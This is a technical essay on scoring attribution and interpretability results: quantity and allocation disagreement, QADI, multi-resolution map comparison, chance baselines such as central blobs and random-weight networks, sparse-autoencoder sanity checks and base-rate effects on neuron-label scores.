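Pontius and Millones wanted to replace kappa with two measures of error that don't refer to chance. Quantity disagreement is the error from highlighting too much or too little, and allocation disagreement is the error from highlighting the wrong places, given how much the map highlights.

### Splitting the error in two

For an image of N cells with F false alarms and M misses:

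quantity disagreement = |F − M|/N

allocation disagreement = 2 × min(F, M)/N

The formulas come from pairing false alarms with misses. Moving one highlighted cell from the background into the target corrects both errors in a pair without changing the number of highlighted cells. These pairs make up the allocation disagreement, and its formula has a factor of 2 because each pair contains two errors. The remaining errors are all false alarms or all misses. They make up the quantity disagreement, and rearranging the highlighted cells cannot remove them. The two components add up to (F + M)/N, the share of cells that the map gets wrong.

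| | Cut A | Cut B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 10 | 30 |
| Misses | 10 | 0 |
| Quantity disagreement | 0% | 30% |
| Allocation disagreement | 20% | 0% |
| Total error | 20% | 30% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two cuts have the same IoU but different kinds of error. Cut A's error is entirely allocation disagreement, and Cut B's is entirely quantity disagreement because no other placement of 60 cells would produce fewer errors.

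False alarms minus misses equals highlighted cells minus target cells, so quantity disagreement is |q − p|. Anyone can compute it without knowing where the target is.

The distinction between quantity and allocation disagreement is older than those terms. Pontius (2000) separated "quantification error" from "location error", and in 2004 he and his co-authors called the components "net" and "swap".

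### Several categories

Some maps sort cells into more than two categories, such as types of land cover or parts of an animal. Each category then has omissions, which are cells that belong to it but carry another label, and commissions, which are cells that carry its label but belong elsewhere. In number of cells:

quantity disagreement for a category = |commissions − omissions|

allocation disagreement for a category = 2 × min(commissions, omissions)

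Researchers calculate the overall figures by adding the figures for each category and halving the sum, because every misclassified cell counts once in its true category and once in the category it was given.

In *Quantity, exchange, and shift components of difference in a square contingency table*, Pontius and Santacruz (2014) split allocation disagreement into exchange and shift. Exchange covers pairs of cells that would both be correct if their labels were swapped, such as a forest cell labelled as farmland and a farmland cell labelled as forest. Shift is the rest. For example, a map might label one forest cell as farmland, one farmland cell as water and one water cell as forest. Every category then has the right number of cells, but no swap between two cells corrects both, so all three errors are shift.

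Pontius, in *Component intensities to relate difference by category with difference overall*, works through a table with ten errors:

| Label on the map | Truly category 1 | Truly category 2 | Truly category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | correct | 1 | 2 |
| Category 2 | 4 | correct | 0 |
| Category 3 | 1 | 2 | correct |

Category 1 has 5 omissions and 3 commissions, category 2 has 3 and 4, and category 3 has 2 and 3. The differences between omissions and commissions are 2, 1 and 1, and half their sum gives a quantity disagreement of 2 cells. Categories 1 and 2 have one pair of swapped cells, as do categories 1 and 3, so exchange accounts for 4 of the 10 disagreeing cells and shift for the remaining 4.

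Shift needs at least three categories. A thresholded attribution map has only two, highlighted and not highlighted, so all of its allocation disagreement is exchange.

### What a threshold can repair

Lowering the threshold on the example map changes both components:

| Highlighted cells | Quantity | Allocation | Total error | Allocation, random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
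| 30 (Cut A) | 0% | 20% | 20% | 42% |
| 60 (Cut B) | 30% | 0% | 30% | 24% |
| 100 | 70% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from Cut B to Cut A removes all of the quantity disagreement but reveals an allocation disagreement of 20%. No threshold can fix this, since only a better ranking of the cells would put more than 20 hits among the top 30. Cut B's allocation disagreement of zero is therefore weaker evidence of good placement than it looks. A blank map and a fully highlighted map also score zero. Allocation disagreement is only comparable between maps that highlight the same share of the image.

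Quantity disagreement often reflects the benchmark's rule more than the method. If the rule keeps the top 25% of cells, quantity disagreement is |0.25 − p| for every method, where p is the fraction of the image the target fills. For a target that fills 5% of the image, that is 20%. If the rule instead keeps cells above some fraction of the map's maximum, the values the method assigns also affect quantity disagreement.

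Moving the threshold doesn't always remove quantity disagreement. The example map has only three distinct values, so it can highlight 30 or 60 cells but not 45. With a 45-cell target, quantity disagreement would be 15% at either threshold. A single threshold for a whole dataset also can't suit both large and small targets.

Harati, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Validating models of one-way land change*, removed quantity disagreement from a test of models that predict where mountain pine beetles will infest forests in British Columbia. They cut off each ranked prediction where the predicted area equalled the area actually infested, which makes misses and false alarms equal.

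Relevance rank accuracy applies the same rule to attribution maps, so quantity disagreement is zero and the score measures allocation alone. With a rank accuracy of r, the map misses a share 1 − r of the target and has an equal number of false alarms:

allocation disagreement = 2p(1 − r)

For Cut A this is 2 × 0.3 × 1/3, or 20%.

Pooling cells from many images can turn quantity disagreement into allocation disagreement. Suppose one map highlights 20 cells too many in a 100-cell image and another highlights 20 too few in a second 100-cell image, with no other errors. Each image has a quantity disagreement of 20% and no allocation disagreement. When the cells are pooled, the 20 false alarms and 20 misses cancel out in the quantity formula, giving a quantity disagreement of zero and an allocation disagreement of 20%. Researchers who want to know whether their threshold is at fault need to compute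 the components for each image before pooling.

### Near misses and distant ones

Allocation disagreement is the same whether a highlighted cell lies just outside the target or in the opposite corner. Pontius ran into this problem when comparing maps of a Massachusetts marsh from 2005 and 2013. Exchange, mostly between two species of cordgrass, made up 56% of the difference between the maps. But the drainage ditches, where one of the species grows, appeared to have moved south, perhaps because the images were misaligned. With pixels only half a metre wide, a small offset is enough to create apparent exchange.

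Comparing maps at coarser resolutions separates small displacements from large ones. Software merges neighbouring cells into squares and records only what proportion of each square belongs to each category, as Pontius and Santacruz (2023), in *Metrics of Difference for Comparing Pairs of Maps or Pairs of Variables*, explain in the manual for their program. Errors that cancel within a square disappear. In this 16-cell image, T marks the target and X the highlighted cells:

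```
   target          near miss       distant miss
  T . | . .        . X | . .        . . | . X
  T . | . .        . X | . .        . . | . X
  ----+----        ----+----        ----+----
  T . | . .        . X | . .        . . | . X
  T . | . .        . X | . .        . . | . X
```

Both maps highlight four cells, so quantity disagreement is zero at every resolution, and the table shows allocation disagreement.

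| Size of the squares | Near miss | Distant miss | Random map, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 50% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 2 by 2 cells | 0% | 50% | 25.7% |
| 4 by 4 cells (whole image) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the finest resolution, neither map has any hits, and both do worse than a random map. With 2 by 2 squares, the near miss becomes a perfect match, because half of each left-hand square is target and half is highlighted. The distant miss stays at 50% until one square covers the whole image. The random map's score falls too, so each resolution needs its own chance level. Hargrove et al. (2006) warn that changing the resolution can dramatically alter any score built on a table of matches and errors.

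The result also depends on where the grid is placed. If the target filled the second column and the map highlighted the third, the two would be adjacent but in different squares, so the disagreement in the middle row of the table would stay at 50%.

In geography, small displacements can account for much of the error. Castella, Pontius and Peethambaram (2011), in *Comparison of Three Maps at Multiple Resolutions*, tested a simulation of land change in a district of Vietnam. Half of the disagreement came from misplacement within squares 506 metres wide, about the size of an average village, an error that would matter to a village planner. Much of the rest came from putting forest and shrub in the wrong half of the district, north or south, which would matter to the district as a whole.

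For attribution maps, the natural square size is one cell of the method's grid. If each Grad-CAM value covers 32 by 32 pixels, comparing the map with the object's outline in squares of that size would test whether Grad-CAM marked the right cells, without penalising it for failing to follow the object's edge. However, the comparison would not show where an object much smaller than a square lies within that square.

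Coarser grids can also help when the annotation is imprecise. *Thematic agreement assessment of gridded, multi-modal geospatial datasets of different semantics* (2024) compares property records with building outlines. On large rural plots, the recorded location can be far from the house, so the two datasets disagree on a fine grid even though both are right. The method compares the datasets at several scales to estimate the probability that such an offset caused each disagreement.

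### Small targets and the missing chance level

Total error is 1 minus accuracy, so nearly blank maps also do well on it when the target is small. A blank map's total error is only p, which equals (H + M)/N. Any other map has a total error of (F + M)/N, which is lower than p only if hits outnumber false alarms, meaning the map's precision is above one half.

A useful map can have more total error than a map that highlights nothing. When Honnef and Pontius highlighted the correct number of pixels in their study of Brazilian cropland, total error was about 12%, nearly all of it allocation disagreement. Highlighting nothing would have given about 10%, even though their ranking of pixels found four times as many of the new fields as random highlighting would.

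The components shrink as the target gets smaller. In the next table, Cut A's true and false positive rates stay fixed while the number of target cells in the 100-cell image changes. The random map highlights the same number of cells as the method.

| Target cells | Quantity | Allocation | Total error | Total error, blank map | Allocation, random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14.3% | 11.4% | 25.7% | 60% | 36.6% |
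| 30 | 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 30% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 3.3% | 15.2% | 5% | 8.3% |

Allocation disagreement on a 5-cell target can never exceed 10%, and a random map gets 8.3%. A disagreement of 3.3% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and readers can't tell how well the method places its highlights without the random map's figure.

Allocation disagreement can be corrected for chance by dividing a map's value by the random map's and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.52 for the 30-cell target and 0.60 for the 5-cell one. This is kappa for location, which Pontius proposed in 2000, and it equals ordinary kappa when the map highlights as many cells as the target contains. In *Best Practices for Classification Accuracy Metrics*, Pontius now attributes his early support for such coefficients to a "flawed thought process". Reporting the two percentages side by side, 20% for the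 method and 42% for random placement, avoids the coefficient but still requires the comparison with chance.

Harati and colleagues compared their beetle models with a more demanding baseline, which predicts that the infestation will spread to the nearest trees. They overlaid the maps to find which of a model's hits the baseline had missed. Two maps with equal allocation disagreement can differ greatly in how many of these hits they contain. In a benchmark of photographs, one map may cover only the parts of objects near the centre of the photo, while the other also covers parts near the edges.

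### A combined index

Feizizadeh, Darabi and colleagues (2022), in *QADI as a New Method and Alternative to Kappa for Accuracy Assessment*, combined the two components into a single number, the quantity and allocation disagreement index:

QADI = √(quantity² + allocation²)

On a graph with quantity disagreement on one axis and allocation disagreement on the other, QADI is a point's distance from the origin, where a perfect map lies. Cut A has a QADI of 0.20 and Cut B has 0.30. The point's position also shows which kind of disagreement is larger, which is more informative than the index.

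Because QADI squares the quantity and allocation components, it depends on how the errors are divided between them. A map with 15 false alarms and 5 misses gets 20 cells wrong, as Cut A does, but its QADI is only 0.14 because its components are 10% each. For attribution maps, there is no apparent reason to consider a mixture of errors better than the same number of one kind.

The main demonstration compares two tables of 500 pixels in four classes, each with 400 pixels correct. In the first, the classes are about equally common and kappa is 0.73. In the second, 445 pixels are water and kappa is just below zero. QADI is 0.20 for both, which Feizizadeh and colleagues present as an advantage over kappa. But QADI does not show that only the first classifier can distinguish the four classes. The second gets all 55 pixels of soil, vegetation and urban land wrong. Labelling every pixel in its table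 as water would have been 89% correct, with a QADI of 0.11.

Feizizadeh and colleagues also calibrated a QADI scale on more than 100 classified satellite images. It rates a QADI below 0.07 as "very high confidence", 0.07 to 0.12 as "high" and 0.12 to 0.20 as "moderate". On the 5-cell target, a blank map scores 0.05, a random map that highlights 5 cells scores about 0.10, and a map with Cut A's rates scores 0.12. The scale therefore puts the blank map in the top band, the random map in the next and the only informative map below both.

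With three or more classes, a correction to the quantity component also makes the result depend on which class is listed last. It compares the combined total of all the other classes, which always gives the same result as comparing the total of the last class alone. For the map that labels everything as water, the corrected quantity disagreement is 3 pixels if urban land is last in the table and 55 if water is. The original formula gives 55 in any order. With two classes the correction changes nothing, so it does not affect attribution benchmarks.

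### How researchers use the components

Researchers often report quantity and allocation disagreement alongside the scores they were meant to replace. *Modelling bush encroachment dynamics using Intensity Analysis and the Cellular Automata model* gives kappa and QADI. *Spatial Heterogeneity-Aware Multi-Hazard Susceptibility and Risk Mapping at Regional Scale* (2026) compares two sets of flood and landslide risk maps by IoU for each risk class and splits the overall disagreement into quantity and allocation. Reporting IoU with this split would also suit attribution maps.

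Pontius and colleagues reviewed 200 articles in 2025. A quarter followed both recommendations of *Death to Kappa*, dropping kappa and reporting quantity and allocation disagreement. Another quarter dropped kappa without reporting these components, a quarter reported both kappa and the components, and a quarter reported kappa without them.

According to Pontius, many articles reported quantity and allocation disagreement without relating them to a research question, then called the results acceptable without saying what that meant. One 2021 article even cited *Death to Kappa* as evidence that kappa is "an excellent statistical parameter".

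## What should count as a chance result?

Kappa and most other chance corrections compare an attribution map with cells highlighted at random. But real attribution maps are usually smooth, many favour the middle of the picture, and most respond to edges and textures. Any of these properties can raise a localisation score even if the map reveals nothing about what the model has learned.

Scoring a null model that shares one of these properties with the real maps shows how much of the score that property accounts for. The table lists five null models, starting with the one least like a real map.

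| Null model | What it shares with the real maps | Explanation of a high score that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | The grid of cells | The target is large |
| Smooth map at a random position | Smoothness and concentration | A few compact maps landed luckily |
| Fixed central blob or average target | The usual position of targets | Objects tend to be in the middle |
| Map made for a different image | Everything the method does to all images alike | The method's fixed preferences match the dataset's |
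| Map from a network with random weights | The image, the method and the architecture | The picture and the architecture produce the map without any learning |

A method that outscores a null model low in the table may still score below one higher up, because the null models aren't listed in order of how hard they are to beat. For example, a central blob can outscore a map made for a different image.

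### Noise and smooth maps

Suppose the target is a block of 5 by 6 cells in an image of 10 by 10, so p, the share of the image that the target fills, is 0.3. A researcher slides an attribution map to a random position and wraps whatever leaves one edge round to the opposite edge. Every cell then has the same expected importance, as it does under noise, so the mass inside the target averages 0.3 whatever the map looks like. Its spread, however, depends heavily on the map:

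| Null map | Mean mass in the target | Standard deviation | Maps with a mass of 0.60 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in every cell | 0.30 | 0.03 | almost none |
| Even patch of 5 by 5 cells | 0.30 | 0.24 | 18% |
| Single cell | 0.30 | 0.46 | 30% |

A researcher needs to know the spread to judge whether a score could be luck. If a method averages a mass of 0.35 over 100 such images, that average is about 19 standard deviations above chance under noise, but only 2 under the random patch.

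Keeping the whole patch inside the frame, instead of wrapping it, also changes the mean. A patch 5 cells wide has only 6 possible positions across a 10-cell image. Each edge column is covered in one of those positions and each of the two middle columns in five, so random placement within the frame favours the centre.

Null maps also need to be as coarse as the real ones. Some methods give one value to a whole region, so many pixels share the maximum. Quantus, a software package for evaluating explanations, counts a hit in the pointing game if any of those pixels lies in the target. In the example, a random cell hits the target 30% of the time, but a random 3 by 3 block of tied cells touches it 56% of the time. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), drawing one pixel at random from each tied region removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole segments of an image.

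Ties can distort AUROC too, depending on the software. Jia and Bruce (2020), in *Revisiting Saliency Metrics*, reduced a map of where people look to three distinct values and got an AUROC of 0.573. Adding faint random noise to break the ties raised it to 0.774. If the software had counted each tie as half correct, the two scores would have been nearly the same. A null map with a different value in every cell has no ties, so it would not have revealed the problem.

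### A shared preference for the centre

Uniform placement also misses the luck that comes from position. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and a method may favour the middle for reasons unrelated to the picture. For each cell i, let aᵢ be the average share of a map's importance that falls on the cell, and let bᵢ be the share of images whose target includes it. If the maps are otherwise unrelated to the targets:

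expected mass = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_N b_N = p + N × (covariance of a and b across the cells)

Uniform placement makes every aᵢ equal to 1/N, so the covariance is zero and the mean is p. If both a and b are higher in the middle, the covariance is positive and the mean rises above p.

Suppose the middle 25 cells of a 100-cell image belong to the target in 60% of images, and the other 75 cells in 20%. The average target then fills 30% of the image, so p is 0.30. A blob that stays within the middle 25 cells has an expected mass of 0.60, twice p, even though it is the same for every image. A map that averages all the targets puts half of its importance in the middle, so its expected mass is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The averaged map is easier to beat on this score than the blob. A benchmark that reports only one fixed map should use whichever of the two scores higher on a separate set of images.

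### How gaze research dealt with the centre

Researchers who predict where people look in a picture have struggled with this problem for years. They call their predictions saliency maps, a name also used for attribution maps. According to *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2017), the term once referred to a proposed map in the brain of local contrast in brightness, colour and orientation, but later came to mean any map that predicts fixations, the points where people's eyes rest. Such a map predicts how people behave, whereas an attribution map is supposed to explain how a model behaves.

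*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) scored several simple baselines on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people for two seconds. The centre baseline is a smooth blob stretched to the picture's shape. The permutation baseline uses the fixations from a different, randomly chosen picture. The single-observer baseline uses one person's fixations to predict everyone else's. The upper limit estimates how well the fixations of an unlimited number of people would predict those of others.

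| Baseline | AUROC | Shuffled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform chance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Permutation | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Centre | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Single observer | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Upper limit | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The centre blob scores two thirds of the way from uniform chance to the upper limit, almost as high as a person who has seen the picture. It also scores higher than the permutation baseline, probably because the fixations from a single picture are patchy, while the blob covers the whole central area.

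Changing the score can reverse the ranking of the null models. One of the other scores, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, heavily penalises a map for giving almost no weight to a place where people looked. On this score, where lower is better, the permutation baseline does worse (6.12) than uniform chance (2.09). Researchers therefore need to rerun their null models for every score they report.

Shuffled AUROC, the last column of the table, is meant to build the correction into the score. Ordinary AUROC compares places where people looked (positives) with places drawn evenly from the rest of the picture (negatives). Shuffled AUROC instead draws its negatives from the places where people looked in other pictures. Those places are mostly near the centre, so a central blob gives equally high values to the positives and the negatives and scores about 0.5.

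The drawback is that correctly predicting that people look at the centre adds almost nothing to the score. For example, people might look mostly at the centre of a picture but also look at an object on the left more often than usual.

| Part of the picture | Share of the area | Fixations in this picture | Fixations in other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Left | 20% | 30% | 10% |
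| Elsewhere | 60% | 20% | 30% |

A map that correctly ranks the centre first, the left second and everything else last has an ordinary AUROC of 0.72, but its shuffled AUROC is 0.485, slightly worse than chance. Swapping the top two areas makes the map wrong about where people look most. This lowers its ordinary AUROC to 0.68 but raises its shuffled AUROC to 0.615.

Kümmerer and colleagues derived the reason. Shuffled AUROC is the probability of picking the fixation that belongs to this picture when it is paired with a fixation from another picture. The best guess is the point with the higher ratio of fixations in this picture to fixations in general. The map that maximises the score is therefore the true distribution of fixations divided by the centre bias, not the true distribution itself. In the example, the ratio is 3 for the left and 0.83 for the centre.

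Bylinskii and colleagues object that looking at the centre is part of how people behave, so a benchmark of gaze prediction shouldn't discount it entirely. Jia and Bruce add that the score can favour maps that avoid the centre. They propose taking the negatives only from the pictures whose fixations differ most from those of the picture being scored. This still penalises a fixed central blob but penalises correct predictions less.

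Another option is information gain, which Bylinskii and colleagues also tested. It is the average of log₂(map's probability/centre baseline's probability) at the points where people looked. The centre baseline scores zero, but a correct central prediction can still score above zero if the map assigns it a higher probability than the baseline does.

Attribution benchmarks could compute a shuffled AUROC by drawing the negatives from the targets of other images. Discounting the photographer's habit of centring the subject is easier to justify here than in gaze research, because an attribution map is not meant to explain that habit. But a map that correctly highlights a dog in the middle of a photograph would still get little credit. Reporting the ordinary score next to the score of a central blob avoids this penalty, and including more images with off-centre targets makes the comparison more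 informative.

### A constant map that rivalled trained models

A correction for the centre of an ordinary photograph may not suit other kinds of image. In 360° panoramas, people look mostly near the horizon. *Simple baselines can fool 360° saliency metrics* (Dahou Djilali, McGuinness and O'Connor, 2021) averaged the gaze maps from the training images of Salient360!, a benchmark of such panoramas, and submitted this average as the prediction for every test image.

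The constant map had an AUROC of 0.768, and a plain band around the horizon scored 0.761. Two neural networks built for panoramas scored 0.777 and 0.774, and two built for ordinary pictures scored 0.704 and 0.690. On a second collection, the same map scored 0.777, although its gaze data came from different scenes. The panorama networks did somewhat better there, at 0.802 and 0.830.

A map of uniformly random values had an AUROC of 0.640 on Salient360!, although the expected value is 0.5. Dahou Djilali and colleagues attribute this to AUROC's tolerance of weak false positives, but that cannot raise the expected score of a random map above 0.5. The way the software sampled or compared the points is a more likely cause, and it may have raised the other scores too.

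Dahou Djilali and colleagues considered whether the networks had merely learned the average map, but rejected this explanation because the networks' maps looked more focused and matched particular parts of each scene. They blamed the scores instead and proposed a new one that treats every pixel as a separate yes-or-no prediction. The new score only partly solved the problem, because it gave one of the specialised networks an error of 2.92 on Salient360!, worse than the constant map's 2.33.

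### Maps made for a different image

The permutation baseline transfers easily to attribution maps. Researchers already have a map for every image in a benchmark, so they only need to score each map against the target of another image. The mismatched maps have the same smoothness, coarseness and bias toward the center as the real ones because they came from the same method. They also supply the method's actual values of a for the expected mass formula.

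A method that beats this baseline must depend on the individual image, but it might not depend on the model. A simple edge detector would pass the test on photographs of a sharp object against a blurred background. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) notes that some attribution methods produce the same map regardless of the network's parameters or which output the researcher asks about. To detect these failures, a researcher has to keep the image fixed and change the network.

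### What an untrained network can find

Networks with random weights can be hard to beat. In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) used a method called SCDA, which sums the activation maps in a network's last convolutional layer and highlights the cells above the average. They drew a box around the highlighted cells and counted it as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on ImageNet and on the bird photographs of CUB.

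| Method and network | ImageNet: trained | ImageNet: random | CUB: trained | CUB: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCDA, ResNet-50 | 51.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| SCDA, vision transformer | 50.9 | 40.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 |
| CAM, ResNet-50 | 52.9 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 26.0 |
| Box around the whole image (no network) | 38.8 | 38.8 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

On ImageNet, an untrained ResNet-50 improves on the score from boxing the whole image by 72% as much as the trained network does. Cao and Wu suspect that this happens because backgrounds have less texture than objects. Many of a convolutional network's units output zero when their input is negative, and more of them do so in plain regions, so the sum of the activations is lower there. Deeper networks did better even with random weights, which fits this explanation. When Cao and Wu replaced the usual activation function with a sigmoid, accuracy on the bird images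 fell from 41.8% to 22.6%.

The same untrained ResNet-50 is a weak baseline for CAM. CAM relies on the weights of the final classification layer, and randomising them lowers its ImageNet score below that of a box drawn around the whole image. The strength of a random-weights baseline therefore depends on the method and architecture as well as the images.

### The dead salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making this comparison routine. Its title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and reportedly asked it to judge their emotions. Standard software found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to track the emotions. The software had tested many small regions, and the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests.

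To reproduce the effect, the paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, after randomising all its weights. At the usual 5% significance level, some components of the activations correlate with whether a sentence is positive or negative. Correcting for the number of tests removes these findings. The harder cases are results far above random guessing but no better than those from the same analysis of a random network.

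The paper's diagnosis separates four problems:

- An estimate can vary with the data or the random seed.
- Even the best explanation of the permitted kind can fit the model badly.
- Several incompatible explanations can fit equally well.
- A researcher can measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example by showing that a concept is readable from a network's activations and claiming that the network uses it.

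The paper considers the deepest problem to be that several explanations can be equally good. In its example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. Both would do better than a random network, so a chance test can't distinguish them. But forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which the circuit with only B fails to predict. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit containing both components predicts every result.

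The test itself handles the simpler problem of results that a random network would also produce. A researcher computes a score on the trained network, randomises the network B times, and repeats the whole analysis each time. Then:

p-value = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high)/(B + 1)

For example, suppose the maps for a trained classifier have an average mass of 0.46 inside targets that fill 30% of the image. The researcher randomises the weights 99 times and runs the same attribution method on every network. The random networks average 0.41, and 3 of them reach 0.46 or more. The p-value is (1 + 3)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. The formula adds 1 to both counts to include the trained network. If training had no effect on the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank, so it would have a 4% chance of ranking in the top four. The trained network scores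 0.16 above the target's share of the image but only 0.05 above the average random network.

With 99 random networks, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, which is low enough for a single test but not for many. Splitting a 5% error rate across BERT's 12 layers requires a p-value of about 0.004 or lower for each layer, which takes at least 239 random networks. The paper says that no dead salmons can remain once the comparison uses fully random weights, but this is too strong, because one test in twenty will still give a false positive at the 5% level.

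The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the vectors that represent individual words and remains after passing through random layers.

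### Interpretable features in untrained transformers

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A language model then writes a description of each feature, based on the text that activates it most. In a common test, a language model is given the description in a separate prompt and has to distinguish text where the words that activate the feature are marked from text where other words are marked. The score is an AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5.

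In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three untrained versions. One had the weights from just before training began. The other two had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the original word vectors. As a noise control, they also gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent representation.

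In the largest model, the untrained versions scored about as well as the trained one, while the noise control scored near 0.5. But their features differed. One feature in a model with its initial weights responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant shoes, software or coaches. Another, in a model with randomised weights, responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". The trained model's features responded to a wider range of words in later layers than in earlier ones, but the untrained versions' features did not. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions well.

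Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is poor evidence that sparse autoencoders have found something learned, but not that they find nothing in trained models. The result was weaker in the smallest Pythia models, where the gap between trained and random versions was larger, and earlier studies found clear gaps in a one-layer transformer and in models trained on chess games. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because concepts in language already appear sparsely, in particular words, so even random layers can preserve them.

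Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. Some versions had random dictionary directions, and others had random rules for when each feature activates. The rest of the autoencoder was trained normally. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single features correspond to known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour.

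These results cast doubt on the scores, but not all the baselines are close to random. One version allows each direction to turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. The activations in the main experiment have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a turn of 37 degrees allows substantial learning. This version lost only about 6% of its accuracy in reconstructing the activations. The versions that keep random directions or activation patterns completely fixed are better tests of whether learning them matters.

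Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, though they explained 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. When the true features are known, researchers can measure recovery directly instead of inferring it from a margin over a random baseline.

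### Are random weights too easy or too hard to beat?

Random weights can be too easy a baseline to beat because redrawing the weights changes so much at once. It can alter the scale of a network's activations, and a method may do badly for that reason alone. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than its initial weights did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing the test "a low bar". With enough random networks, even a tiny improvement becomes statistically significant. Cao and Wu's trained ResNet-50 scored about six standard deviations above its random versions on ImageNet, but was only 3.7 percentage points better.

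Random weights can also set the chance baseline too high, because a random network may contain real information about the target. An untrained ResNet-50 locates objects, and the "Stark" feature responds to a particular piece of text. Treating their scores as chance would count these correct results as luck, so random networks are better used as a baseline for what training adds.

The right baseline depends on the claim. To show that a map locates the dog in a photograph, a method needs to beat a central blob and maps made for other images. To show that the map reflects something the network learned, it also needs to beat maps made from the same network with random weights. A method that fails this last test may still be right, since a trained network might rely on the same contrast between object and background that an untrained one picks up. For circuits, researchers often use random circuits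 of equal size as the baseline.

Randomising only part of a network allows more specific claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses probes to predict latitude and longitude from place names, to test whether a small Pythia model represents where places are. The word vectors alone explain about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowers this to about 38% by the last layer, whereas the trained layers preserve or slightly improve it. The trained model is then about 25 standard deviations above the random versions. Because both use the same word vectors, this difference must come from the trained layers.

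## How do base rates and size affect scores for neurons and circuits?

Scores for neuron labels and circuits have chance levels too. A label's score depends on how often the neuron activates and how many examples the label covers. A circuit's score depends on how much of the network it keeps.

### What a label's score measures

A label is a short description of what activates a neuron, such as "dogs". To test it, researchers run a set of examples through the network and record the neuron's activation on each one. They find out which examples show a dog from existing annotations, or by asking people or another model. The score measures how well the neuron's activations match the presence of a dog. Researchers test the features of sparse autoencoders in the same way.

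Because the label is being tested, the target is the set of examples that activate the neuron, and the highlighted examples are those that show the label's concept. For the label "dog", recall is the share of examples activating the neuron that show a dog, and precision is the share of dog examples that activate the neuron. Some papers treat the dog examples as the target instead, which swaps recall and precision but doesn't change IoU, F1 or correlation.

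Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put the evaluation methods of 19 studies into this form. They found that perhaps the most common one measures only recall. In that test, people look at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the label fits them. The problem shows up in a small example, with six pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that activates only on the pets:

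| Label | Pictures covered | Recall | Chance recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". The extra pictures that "animal" covers don't activate the neuron, so they don't affect recall. Chance recall is the share of the pictures that a label covers, and "animal" covers all of them, so its perfect recall equals the chance level. Precision has the opposite weakness, because it is the same for "pet" as for the narrower "dog" and "cat".

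The score also depends on how common the concept is in the chosen examples. Suppose a neuron activates on 80% of dog examples and 1% of all others:

| Share of examples that show a dog | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 0.1% | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

The neuron is the same in every row. When dogs are rare, most of its activations come from the 1% of non-dog examples that also activate it, so "dogs" becomes a worse description of what activates it. The low scores are correct for that set of examples, but they can't be compared with scores from a set with more dogs.

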